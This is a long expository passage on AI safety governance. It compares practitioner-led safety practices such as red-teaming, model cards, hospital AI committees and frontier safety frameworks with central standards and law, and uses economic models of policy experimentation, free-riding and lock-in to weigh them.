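# Improvised Practice and Central Standards in Early AI Safety

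## What improvised practice, central standards and lock-in are

In AI safety, improvised practice is any safety procedure that practitioners devise and run themselves, without an outside rule to follow. A central standard is a single specification that a standards body, certifier or government sets for many organisations. Much of what people now do to keep AI systems safe started as improvisation because the systems arrived before the rules. These early experiments could show what works and so lead to better standards. Or they could lead to lock-in, where organisations settle into inconsistent, mediocre procedures and then find them too expensive to give up. The dispute is over which of these happens and under what conditions.

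Most of the AI evidence comes from four practices. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. AI laboratories took it up before any regulator required it, and chose their own testers, targets and definitions of failure. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that describes its uses, training, test results and limits. Open-source developers were writing model cards years before any government required something similar.

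A hospital AI committee is a group within a hospital or health system that approves and monitors the AI tools used there. Hospitals began forming these committees while federal rules lagged behind the products vendors were selling. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026.

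### From practice to binding law

A practice is whatever an organisation does, whether or not anyone has written it down. Red-teaming was still mostly a practice in this sense in 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes a plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that put red-teaming among the testing protocols that may need further work before anyone can standardise them.

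A voluntary standard is more formal. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* gives the usual definition, which is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". An AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes as the first management system standard for AI. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes (who is responsible, who reviews what) but doesn't set how safe the product must be. Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard until a regulator refers to it. Lawmakers can copy its text into a regulation or cite it. As *Private standards*, a paper from the International Organization for Standardization, explains, following the standard then becomes part of complying with the law, or creates a presumption of compliance.

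A certification requirement is a condition that an organisation or product must meet before an outside body will certify it. The clearest AI example comes from American health-records software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that vendors of certified products have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply (a sepsis alert, for instance) since the start of 2025. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), called these its "AI model card" requirements. In October 2026 ONC finalised a rule that drops them, which takes effect around the turn of the year.

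Soft law consists of commitments, guidance and codes that carry no legal penalty. One example is the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries issued in October 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as voluntary, with eleven commitments for developers of advanced models, including red-teaming. Many writers use the term more broadly. *Soft law 2.0*, a survey from Arizona State University, counts anything that sets substantive expectations which governments can't directly enforce, including voluntary standards and certification schemes. It found 634 AI programmes published by the end of 2019. Of these, 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies, while only 60 were standards and 16 were certification or similar voluntary programmes. Governments initiated about a third of the total, so soft law is much more than industry self-regulation.

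Binding law is a rule that a government can enforce with a penalty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The section comes from SB 53, a 2025 act that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

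These labels describe legal form, which can mislead about how voluntary an instrument is in practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal status rather than practical effect. That is a sensible way to build a catalogue, but it leaves open whether anyone could refuse to comply. For example, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of ONC's October rule, calls ONC's certification programme voluntary. Yet hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, so a vendor without the certificate would struggle to sell to them. Similarly, the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan’s AI Governance Really Soft?* points out that Japanese government guidelines work as de facto conditions where public funding depends on following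 them.

Codification means writing an existing practice into a standard or a law. A practice may pass through several of these forms between company experiment and statute. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), likens soft law to a "living laboratory" for ideas that legislators might codify later. A practice may never reach statute, and codification can be reversed. The model-card requirement for health software became part of a federal certification rule and is now being removed.

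### Who decides, and how uniform the result is

Arguments about AI standards often conflate who decides, the organisations themselves or an outside authority, with how uniform the result is. Practices can vary under an outside authority and can become uniform without one.

Suppose a website that hosts AI models offers a blank model-card template, and most developers fill it in because it is there. Their cards will share the same headings although nobody required it. This is convergence, which means that organisations come to use the same practice, whether or not anyone orders them to. A law, by contrast, can impose requirements without producing convergence. California's statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of the model's files. But developers choose their own thresholds, so two companies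 could set quite different ones and both comply.

| | Organisations end up with much the same practice | Organisations keep different practices |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside authority decides** | Developers copy one popular model-card template | Laboratories each design their own red-teaming |
| **An outside authority decides** | ONC sets one list of 31 disclosures for certified health software | California orders each large frontier developer to write its own framework |

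Real cases often fall between the cells. In 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, jointly published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It lists seven elements of responsible use, including a formal governance structure, but leaves each hospital to decide whether that structure is a separate team and who sits on it.

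Several authorities setting standards at once can also produce variety. The Joint Commission now certifies hospitals' use of AI, and in December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities. It will evaluate how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A hospital with a radiology department may have to answer to both. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. Although an authority approved each of these standards, companies that choose among them can still differ widely in their practices.

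The two questions should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. If a customer can't compare two laboratories' red-teaming results, the problem is uniformity, and a shared reporting format might solve it without any law. A shared format wouldn't help a customer who doubts that a laboratory will publish bad news about its own model, because that is a problem of authority. Harmonisation, in which a central authority replaces several local practices with one, changes both uniformity and authority, which may be why people so often treat them as a single choice.

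### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in means that organisations keep a practice even though they know of a better one and could adopt it, because switching would be too expensive or disruptive. They may have to pay for new software and training. They may also lose a long run of past results that only make sense under the old method, or fall out of step with everyone else. Falling out of step is more inconvenient the more users the old practice has, which is an example of what economists call increasing returns.

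The definition is strict, and it needs to be, because three more ordinary situations look much the same from outside.

Variation in practice is not by itself evidence of lock-in. If ten laboratories use ten different red-teaming protocols, each may still be free to change its protocol next month. They would be locked in if all ten agreed that some common protocol was better but each kept its own because switching would mean discarding years of software and trend data.

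Slow change can also be mistaken for lock-in. A hospital partway through an eighteen-month replacement of a poor monitoring procedure is slow, but it isn't locked in. If change is under way, the share of hospitals with the better procedure should rise from year to year. New hospitals are also informative because they have no old procedure to abandon. If they choose the better procedure, the old one is probably being phased out. If they knowingly choose the worse one because vendors, insurers and neighbouring hospitals all expect it, lock-in becomes a much more plausible diagnosis.

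Finally, organisations may agree on a practice because it is good. Surgeons everywhere scrub their hands before operating, and nobody calls this lock-in, because nobody knows of a better alternative that the habit is keeping out. A claim of lock-in therefore needs a named alternative and some evidence that it is better. Warnings about AI standards don't always name one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, for instance, mentions "locked-in effects" as a danger when soft-law schemes compete for market share. This is a reasonable worry about how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't document a case where it did.

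### What would make a standard better

The claim that experiments lead to "better" standards has no clear meaning until we specify what the standards should be better at. Four criteria cover most of what people seem to want from standards.

The first is validity, meaning that a standard should measure what it claims to measure. The Joint Commission's certificate, launched in June 2026, covers areas such as governance, data management and staff training. It doesn't validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate can be good evidence that a hospital supervises its AI tools, but a patient would be wrong to take it as evidence that a particular sepsis alert works.

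Comparability means that one organisation's results can be measured against another's. ONC's fixed list makes predictive tools fairly comparable, since a hospital choosing between two of them can look up the same 31 items for each. California's arrangement allows less comparison, because a model that crosses one company's danger threshold might fall below another's.

Coverage is the reach of a standard to weak organisations as well as strong ones. It is easy to neglect because the strong ones volunteer first. The Joint Commission designed its certificate for organisations from major health systems to small rural clinics, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), and any healthcare organisation may apply. The first to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which describes itself as the largest health network in New Jersey. Its medical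 informatics chief said the network had been refining its AI governance for years, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026). One early certificate can't settle whether the design works for small clinics, which are a harder test than a large network with years of governance work.

A standard also needs revisability, so that people can change it when the evidence changes. California's statute partly provides for this. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions. ONC finalised the removal of its model-card requirement less than two years after the requirement took effect. But its stated reasons for the October rule as a whole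 were lower burden, more flexibility and more innovation, and Pennic (2026) reports the savings in the headline, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. A rule that officials can drop to save money is revisable only in a weak sense, because the criterion requires that changes be based on findings about whether the rule works.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose a certifier wants hospitals to test a sepsis alert and gives them all the same file of past patient records from big-city hospitals. The file contains 100 sepsis cases, and the alert catches 85. Even the smallest clinic can afford to run the test, and rival products can be tested on the same records, so coverage and comparability are excellent. But the test's validity is doubtful for a rural clinic whose patients are older and arrive later in their illness.

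So the certifier considers having each hospital test the alert on its own patients instead. A large hospital with 200 sepsis cases a year finds that the alert catches 164 of them, or 82%, which is a reliable estimate of how well it works on the hospital's own patients. The rural clinic has 12 cases and the alert catches 6. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so the clinic learns little from the test. The certifier also can't safely compare the two results, because the same software will score higher where the cases are more obvious.

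The certifier might then go back to the shared file and add rural records to it every year. This improves validity and makes the standard respond to evidence. But the next year the alert catches 79 cases in 100, and nobody can tell from the score whether the product got worse or the file got harder.

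## The argument for letting practitioners experiment first

The basic argument for letting practitioners experiment first is that whoever sets the standard can then choose among methods people have tried. The certifier choosing a test for the sepsis alert, for example, would have an easier job if hospitals had already used both tests for a few years. By then it might be clear whether testing on a shared file of records or on each hospital's own patients gave better warning of trouble.

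*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of this argument for AI. Companies try out different ways of governing their own work, and best practices emerge. Standards bodies then draw on those practices, and lawmakers turn the standards into law.

Schuett and colleagues mainly wanted to help best practices emerge. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices for developers that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 practices. Agreement on red-teaming reached 98%. A standards body can use this kind of agreement, but it isn't an experimental result. Someone can be certain that laboratories should red-team without knowing which method finds the most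 faults. So a practice can reach a standards body on expert opinion alone, before any company's trial has produced results. Schuett and colleagues note that the four steps often run in parallel, so the path is more useful for explaining where good standards get their content than for predicting when each step happens.

### Brandeis's laboratory and Dorf and Sabel's rolling rules

The best-known statement of the idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma had limited who could make and sell ice, and the majority held that a state could not restrict competition in an essentially private business. Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*,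 the dissent reflected support for a larger regulatory role for government as well as devotion to federalism. Brandeis was defending the freedom to regulate in new ways, although people also use the laboratory metaphor to argue against regulation.

Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation*, traces Brandeis's idea back to James Bryce, who wrote in 1888 that American states profit from one another's experience with laws that worked well or badly. Neither Bryce's remark nor Brandeis's explains how one state's lessons reach another. Callander and Harstad (2013) point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that an experiment posing no risk to the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit.

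Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, propose the missing mechanism. In their scheme, local governments are largely free to choose their own goals and methods but must share what they learn in return. A central agency sorts them into comparable groups, since a rural school learns little from comparing itself with a big-city one. The agency then convenes each group so that its members can describe what they do and agree on how to measure the results.

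The measures have to cover more than each locality's preferred aim. A prison system reports on both discipline and reoffending, for example, whether it focuses mainly on rehabilitation or punishment. Officials then can't tell citizens that one aim rules out the other if a comparable place is achieving both.

Dorf and Sabel expect places with poor results to try to avoid all this. These places may ask to join a group of equally weak performers, or propose measures that conceal more than they reveal. Dorf and Sabel answer that a few willing participants are enough to start with. The agency publishes their results, and dissatisfied residents elsewhere ask why their own government can't do as well. The agency can also treat obstruction as a breach of the terms on which the locality accepted national funds.

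The agency also uses these comparisons to set minimum rules, which it keeps revising. Dorf and Sabel call them "rolling best-practice rules". Suppose five factories leak 2, 5, 6, 9 and 20 litres of solvent a day. In the stricter version, the agency makes 2 litres the standard and gives the other factories a fixed period to match it, by the same method or an equivalent one. If a factory later gets down to 1 litre, that becomes the standard. In the gentler version, the agency starts with the worst factory. It declares 20 litres unacceptable, waits for that factory to improve, and then tightens the limit so that whichever factory is now worst has to improve too.

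Under the stricter version, a factory with a better method gains by making it public, because its competitors must then spend money to catch up. Dorf and Sabel contrast this with tradable pollution permits, where a company that knows how to cut emissions earns more from its spare permits if its competitors never find out how.

### The argument as six premises

Put together, the case for letting practitioners go first rests on six claims:

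1. Nobody yet knows which practice works best.
2. Practitioners are able and willing to try different things.
3. Other people can see the results and compare them.
4. Other organisations adopt what works.
5. Whoever codifies the practice picks the best version and can revise it later.
6. Failed trials harm few outsiders.

The argument can still hold if some of its assumptions fail. If good practices don't spread on their own, a lawmaker who can recognise them may still require everybody to adopt them. If failed trials hurt outsiders, standards may still improve, although people other than the practitioners will have borne the harm. But if nobody can see or compare the results, neither imitators nor lawmakers can tell which practices work.

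Sometimes people do know what works. Statisticians knew long before anyone sold a sepsis alert that you should test a prediction on patients whose records didn't help to build it. A hospital that relearns this from its own failures has made an avoidable mistake. Defenders of experiment can reply that knowing the aim seldom settles how to achieve it. Dorf and Sabel argue that a Congress that wants safer roads shouldn't require a higher drinking age, because a state might do better with driver education or safety devices. The reply seems right, but it only supports freedom over questions that are still open, and doesn't justify continuing to experiment with a method that is clearly worse than one already available.

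Ability is a smaller worry at a large AI developer than at a rural clinic with 12 sepsis cases a year, but willingness is a problem at both.

### Why practitioners might wait for each other

Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million comparing ways to red-team a model and then publishes the results. A rival can learn much the same by reading the paper. If both laboratories expect this, each may wait for the other to spend the money. This free-riding is the standard economic objection to relying on local experiments. Rose-Ackerman (1980) applied it to American states in *Risk Taking and Reelection*. As Livermore summarises the point, a state has little reason to pay for knowledge when most of the benefit goes to other states.

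Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, asked when local governments are worse experimenters than a central one. In the model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an untested one in each of two periods. The more correlated the regions' results are, the more a trial in one reveals about the other. A central government takes account of what both regions would learn, but it has to run the same policy in both.

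Strumpf finds that the central government experiments more than local governments do once the correlation between regions' results is high enough, and that the correlation needed falls as the number of regions rises. This is a problem for the argument that local experiments are good because everybody can learn from them, since the more useful a neighbour's results are, the more tempting it is to wait for them.

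When there are two untested policies, however, each region can observe its neighbour's trial, so it learns more by trying the other policy than by repeating the same one. Free-riding then discourages duplicate trials and can promote diverse ones, as defenders of local experiment want. Strumpf proves only that this may happen, but the result shows that free-riding need not leave every region waiting for others to experiment.

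Competition may also encourage experimentation, since a politician might want credit for a successful innovation. Strumpf adds a bonus for outperforming the neighbour and finds that the effect depends on what voters reward. Experimentation stays the same or increases if they reward the most successful experiment, but decreases if they reward the best current results, because the familiar policy usually looks better in the short run. An AI laboratory faces a similar incentive if its customers want a clean test report and don't ask how hard the test was.

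### How free-riding changes the experiments themselves

In Strumpf's model, regions choose from a fixed set of options. Callander and Harstad let regions choose where to experiment along a continuous line, and find that free-riding can distort this choice even when every region experiments.

Their model has two districts. Each has an ideal kind of policy, which is a point on the line. In health reform, for example, one district might want more redistribution and the other more reliance on markets. The distance between the two ideal points is *h*. The model runs in three stages:

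- Each district picks the location of its own policy.
- Each decides whether to pay a cost *k* to experiment with that policy. An experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and success makes the policy worth 1 more.
- Both see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's.

A district is also worse off the further the policy it ends up with is from its ideal policy. Similarly, two AI laboratories might design different safety tests because one worries mostly about criminals misusing its models and the other about models acting on their own. Either could use the other's test, but it would suit them less well than their own.

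Suppose *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, and the cost of a distance *x* is *x*²/2. If both districts experiment at their ideal points, each has a one-in-two chance of success, and success is worth 1. There is a one-in-four chance that a district fails while its neighbour succeeds, in which case it copies the neighbour and gets 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875. If both fail, it gets nothing. Each district's expected benefit is therefore 0.5 + 0.219 = 0.719, and subtracting the experiment's cost of 0.3 leaves 0.419.

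The two districts could do slightly better by compromising. If each moves its experiment 0.125 towards the other, the experiments are only 0.25 apart. Each experiment is then a little off its district's ideal point, but copying a successful neighbour lowers a district's payoff by 0.070 instead of 0.125. Each district's overall payoff rises to about 0.427, the best they can do jointly. In general, the best distance for each to move is *p*(1 − *p*)*h*, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that a district fails while its neighbour succeeds, the only case in which the neighbour's experiment is useful to it.

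Neither arrangement is stable, because a district that skips its own experiment saves 0.3 and still has an even chance of copying a success. At the ideal points, waiting yields 0.438, compared with 0.419 for experimenting alongside the neighbour. Waiting yields even more after the compromise, because the neighbour's policy is then a better fit. A district left to experiment alone at its ideal point gets only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

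So each district has a reason to make waiting less attractive to the other, which it can do by moving its own experiment further away. In the equilibrium where both experiment, each has moved 0.15 outwards from its ideal point, which puts the experiments 0.8 apart. At that distance, neither district does better by waiting than by experimenting, and each gets about 0.389.

| Where the experiments are | Distance apart | Payoff to each if both experiment | Payoff from waiting while the other experiments |
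|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 0.25 | 0.427 | 0.461 |
| Ideal points | 0.50 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Decentralised equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

Both districts would be better off experimenting at their ideal points, but neither can trust the other to keep doing so. The resulting loss is modest, about 9% of the best joint payoff. Counting experiments would not reveal it, because two experiments happen in every row of the table.

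Districts that start out more alike have to move further apart, because similar districts are more tempted to copy each other's policies. With these numbers, districts whose ideal points are about 0.63 apart can stay where they are and get 0.4 each, more than the 0.389 the more similar pair gets. If the ideal points are less than about 0.26 apart, discouraging the free-rider requires too great a sacrifice, and only one district experiments.

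### When the prospect of harmonisation helps

Now suppose that a central authority will later impose one district's policy on both. It will pick a successful policy over a failed one, and choose between them with equal chance if the results are the same. This is wasteful after the fact, since a district may have to give up a policy that suits it for one that is no better. But it gives each district an extra reason to try beforehand, because a district that doesn't succeed may have to live with its neighbour's failed policy. Callander and Harstad compare this to a tournament in which the winner keeps its own policy.

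Harmonisation can also weaken the incentive to experiment. If both districts succeed, one of them still loses its successful policy, which makes success less valuable. On balance, harmonisation strengthens the incentive when *p* is below 0.5, because failure is then more likely than success, and weakens it when *p* is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, as in the worked example, the two effects cancel. The experiments would stay 0.8 apart and the payoff would fall from 0.389 to 0.339, because the districts would lose from uniformity and gain nothing in return.

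Callander and Harstad give an example where harmonisation helps. They set *p* = 1/3 and *k* = 1/4, and make the loss from distance *x*² instead of *x*²/2. Harmonisation then gives the better result if the ideal points are at least 0.24 but less than 0.35 apart; below 0.24, the comparison doesn't apply. At a distance of 0.3, for instance, districts that keep control of their own policies place their experiments 0.83 apart and get 0.179 each. If they expect harmonisation, they place them 0.56 apart and get 0.206 on average. The experiments are still further apart than the ideal points, but each is more useful to the other district.

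Another remedy is to have districts that copy a successful policy pay the inventor, which makes success more valuable and waiting less attractive. Callander and Harstad show that the right payment achieves the best joint outcome without any harmonisation.

### How far AI companies fit the model

The model is about governments, though Callander and Harstad suggest that the reasoning could also apply to joint ventures and research partnerships between firms. Parts of it carry over easily to AI developers. A new safety test costs money and may not work. If it works, a rival can copy it, but because developers have different products and worries, the copied test will fit the rival less well than one designed in-house.

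The treatment of results is much less realistic. In the model, both districts can see at once whether an experiment succeeded. A laboratory whose red-teamers find nothing doesn't know whether the model is safe or the testers were poor, and its rivals know even less. This uncertainty weakens free-riding, because waiting is pointless if there will be nothing to copy. Callander and Harstad even find that slightly imperfect copying can help. In their worked example, if a copier captured only 92.5% of a success, the districts would return to their ideal points and get 0.4 each instead of 0.389. This is hardly a defence of secrecy, since a copier still gets almost everything.

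The model also leaves out harm to third parties. Each district lives with its own policy, but much of the damage from a poor safety test falls on people outside the company that designed it. Suppose a developer captures only half the value of a successful test. An experiment that costs 0.3 then brings it an expected benefit of 0.25. The developer won't run it even if there are no rivals whose results it could wait for, so preventing free-riding wouldn't help.

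The districts in the basic model also don't care whether anyone copies them. A company might mind if its safety record is a selling point, or might welcome imitation if it makes the company's reporting format the one everybody expects. Callander and Harstad look at the second kind of case, in which both sides gain from sharing a policy, and find that districts with quite different ideal points may then move towards each other without any central authority.

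The tournament is the hardest part to apply. It works only if developers expect an authority to impose one company's practice on the rest. California's statute orders each large developer to write its own framework, so having the best one doesn't make rivals adopt it. The number of companies also matters. Callander and Harstad prove that local control is always better when there are at least 1/*p* districts, where *p* is the chance that an experiment succeeds. If each developer counts as a district, harmonisation among five developers could help only if *p* were less than one in five.

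The model shows that variety in safety practices isn't automatically a sign of healthy experimentation. But nothing here shows that AI companies deliberately make their practices awkward for rivals to use. Having different products may be enough to explain any differences in their red-teaming methods.

### Whether anyone learns from the results

Evidence from American states suggests that one state's results may not reach the others. *Regulatory Islands* (Wiseman, 2014) finds that state officials often don't know what rules other states have, let alone how well those rules work, and describes such states as laboratories on islands. The problem is worst in technical fields without uniform codes, such as health care and fracking for oil and gas.

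There are far fewer leading AI developers than American states, so they should find it easier to keep track of one another. But they may not want others to track them too closely. Of the 50 practices in Schuett and colleagues' survey, notifying other laboratories got the lowest average score, 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. Having laboratories scrutinize one another got 0.7, while red-teaming got 1.8. None of the respondents disagreed with sharing information about security across the industry, so they weren't opposed to sharing in general.

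Practices are hard to compare even when their results are public. Livermore cites a complaint by Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley that decentralised policy is like a medical trial in which the patients choose their own treatment. If the best-staffed hospitals choose the most demanding way to monitor their AI tools and have the fewest incidents, the reason could be the monitoring or the staffing.

Dorf and Sabel would compare like with like and not expect too much precision. They want comparisons to show differences large enough to start a local argument about what to improve, and they don't expect anyone to reproduce another place's programme exactly. Wiseman wants the federal government to fund and partly manage the collection of information about state rules. Both are sensible replies, but both involve a central body while practitioners are still experimenting, well before the point at which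 Schuett and colleagues' path reaches standard-setters.

Organisations that can see which practices work may still copy different ones. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Those states probably gave little thought to whether the law was any good. But Strumpf also cites a survey in which state legislators reported evaluating other states' policies before proposing their own. We therefore can't tell from convergence alone whether organisations copied carefully.

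Livermore suggests that people may learn a great deal from experiments, but not what we'd like them to learn. When American towns began to ban smoking in bars, other towns could find out whether the bars lost customers. Livermore calls this deliberative information, because it bears on whether the policy is good for people. But politicians could also find out whether voters punished the councillors who had supported a ban, and tobacco companies whether to campaign about damage to small businesses or about "smokers' rights". This is political information, and well-organised groups with money are usually in the best position to use it.

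Livermore concludes that decentralised experiments can produce too little useful information and too much harmful information. Each town bears the burden of its own experiment, but other places receive most of the benefits, and they also suffer most of the harm when lobbyists there apply what they have learned.

Smoking bans turned out fairly well for defenders of experiment. Studies found few if any losses to local businesses, the politicians who acted early faced little backlash, and health campaigners used both facts to spread the bans. Livermore admits that someone in the mid-1990s could reasonably have predicted the opposite, given the strength of the tobacco lobby. So the distinction is more useful for knowing what to look for than for predicting who will gain.

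An AI company that publishes a voluntary safety framework may learn which tests catch dangerous capabilities. It will also learn which promises satisfy journalists and legislators while demanding the least of the company, and its rivals can copy both lessons. The political lesson may well be easier to learn, because people react to a published promise within days, while it can take years to find out whether a test for a rare danger works.

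### Whether codifiers choose well

People who turn practices into rules may adopt whatever is already available. Wiseman, in *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation*, describes how this happened with fracking. The public wanted to know which chemicals companies were using, federal disclosure rules were weak, and people were discussing federal intervention. The industry and state regulators then built a website where companies could disclose their chemicals. Later, some state rules required companies to use it, and others accepted it as one option. This may have been a successful move from practice to law, but a regulator who already has a working website has little reason to ask whether a different design would have given the public more information.

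The premise also concerns how rules are revised. Dorf and Sabel observe that conventional safety rules often come out of a hard-won compromise between producers and the people exposed to the hazard. Nobody is eager to reopen it, so the rule outlives the conditions it was meant for. They propose rolling rules, which an agency updates whenever somebody does better than the current standard, so it doesn't need to renegotiate the whole compromise.

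The reply works best where the agency can count something hard to dispute, such as litres of leaked solvent. The danger of an AI model has no such measure. If an agency set its standard by whichever developer reported the fewest dangerous findings in red-teaming, it would reward the company that looked least hard. A rolling rule for AI would first need a measure that developers can't improve by testing less, and finding one is a large part of the experiments' purpose.

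Callander and Harstad suggest a cruder form of revision, in which the central authority hands the question back. They note that experimentation tends to stop once an issue has been centralized. Their example of a reversal is American welfare policy in the 1990s, when the federal government seemed to have run out of ideas and returned authority to the states. They offer this as a conjecture, but it is a useful reminder that a lawmaker who has codified a practice too early has options besides defending it.

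### Who bears the cost of failure

Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country is most plausible when the policy's effects stay within the state. Oklahoma's licensing scheme for ice was unlikely to hurt anyone in Ohio. The effects of an AI experiment are harder to confine to the people running it. When a hospital committee tries a new way of monitoring a sepsis alert, the risk falls on patients, who don't sit on the committee, and a model released after weak testing can reach users around the world at once.

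Dorf and Sabel consider products whose early failures would be catastrophic, such as medicines and food. Regulators can't safely wait to see which producers of these do best, so Dorf and Sabel propose controls on the production process. Food companies identify the points where contamination is most likely, such as harvest or transport, and put a check at each one. The regulator makes the best existing checks the initial standard and revises it as producers learn more. Dorf and Sabel recommend similar rules for products that change faster than anyone can fully test them, and in 1998 they already counted much software among these. Under such a system, producers can still experiment, but they start from the best existing practice.

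Defenders of experiment can also point out that trying a new safety procedure differs from trying a new product. If a laboratory adds an experimental red-teaming method to its usual tests and the method finds nothing, outsiders are no worse off than before. This holds as long as the laboratory keeps its usual tests and nobody relies too much on the new method. A hospital that installs an untested monitoring dashboard and then stops its monthly review of patient records has given up a check that worked. If the dashboard misses a failing sepsis alert, patients are harmed, and the hospital may not learn for some time that its experiment has failed.

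## The argument that early practice becomes fixed

The argument for letting practitioners go first has six premises, and none of them concerns timing. Organisations may try different practices, as the argument requires, and still settle on one before anybody knows which works best. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this can happen even when each organisation chooses sensibly. The usual reference is his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which grew out of a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

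### Arthur's model with two review templates

In the model, people with worn-out equipment arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two replacements, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. They can't delay the choice, and they keep whatever they pick. Each adoption of an option makes it more valuable to the next adopter. Everyone knows what both options are currently worth, and nobody owns either option, so nobody can promote it with a discount.

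Suppose hospitals are choosing a template for reviewing AI tools before their staff use them. Template A starts from the risks to patients, and template B starts from the quality of the data. Each hospital values its preferred template 3 points more than the other. Each hospital already using a template adds 1 point to that template's value, perhaps because there are more completed reviews to learn from.

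| | Value of template A | Value of template B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that prefers A | 10 + number of A users | 7 + number of B users |
| Hospital that prefers B | 7 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

While the numbers stay close, every hospital picks its favourite. If A gets 3 users ahead by chance, a hospital that prefers B finds the two templates equally valuable, and we can assume it still picks B. Once A is 4 users ahead, even a new hospital that prefers B gets 1 point more from A, so every hospital from then on picks A.

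For example, the first eight hospitals might prefer A, B, A, A, A, B, A and A. That leaves A with six users and B with two. If the ninth hospital prefers B, it still chooses A, because A is now worth 13 to it and B is worth 12.

Until one template leads by 4 adopters, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either one. It takes an average of 4 × 4 = 16 adopters for one template to gain that lead, after which everyone chooses it. Slightly more than half of runs reach this point within 12 adopters, but about one in nine is still undecided after 30.

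Each template wins half the time in this example. If the hospitals that prefer A felt twice as strongly, with a gap of 6, B would need a lead of 7 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 4. A would then win seven times out of eleven because its supporters were more attached to it, and the result would not show which template finds more faults.

The model also shows why the timing of an intervention matters. When A's lead reaches 4, a payment of 2 points would persuade the next hospital that prefers B to choose it. Twenty adopters later, the payment would have to exceed 21 points. Arthur therefore concludes that small taxes or subsidies stop working once one option is far enough ahead.

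So far nobody has lost much, because neither template is better for everyone. Arthur's 1989 article has a more worrying example, reproduced in a survey by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in which all the adopters are alike. Option A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while option B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and later adopters keep choosing it for the same reason. If each value holds for ten adopters, the first hundred get 1,450 in total from A, when they could have had 1,750 from B. A quick checklist could prevail over a demanding safety test in the same way if the test only becomes good after many hospitals have used it and reported its faults.

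Increasing returns don't always have this effect. If a review template stopped gaining value after its second user, its popularity could never make up for a preference gap of 3, and both templates would stay in use. Arthur makes the same point about technologies whose gains level off. An argument that a safety practice will become fixed therefore has to show that the gain from its spread outweighs the differences between users. The needs of a rural clinic and a large hospital may differ too much for that to happen.

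### What could hold a safety practice in place

Four things might produce increasing returns in safety practice: trained staff, software built around a template, comparability with past results, and legal protection for doing what peers do. Historians have documented close parallels in other industries to the staff and software effects, and to one kind of comparability. The evidence that legal protection has this effect is thinner, and all four effects are still conjecture in AI safety.

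The best-known case of trained staff entrenching an early practice is the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert recounts that early schools taught eight-finger typing only on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new learners more reason to choose QWERTY. A red-teaming protocol could spread in the same way if experienced testers moved between laboratories and kept using it.

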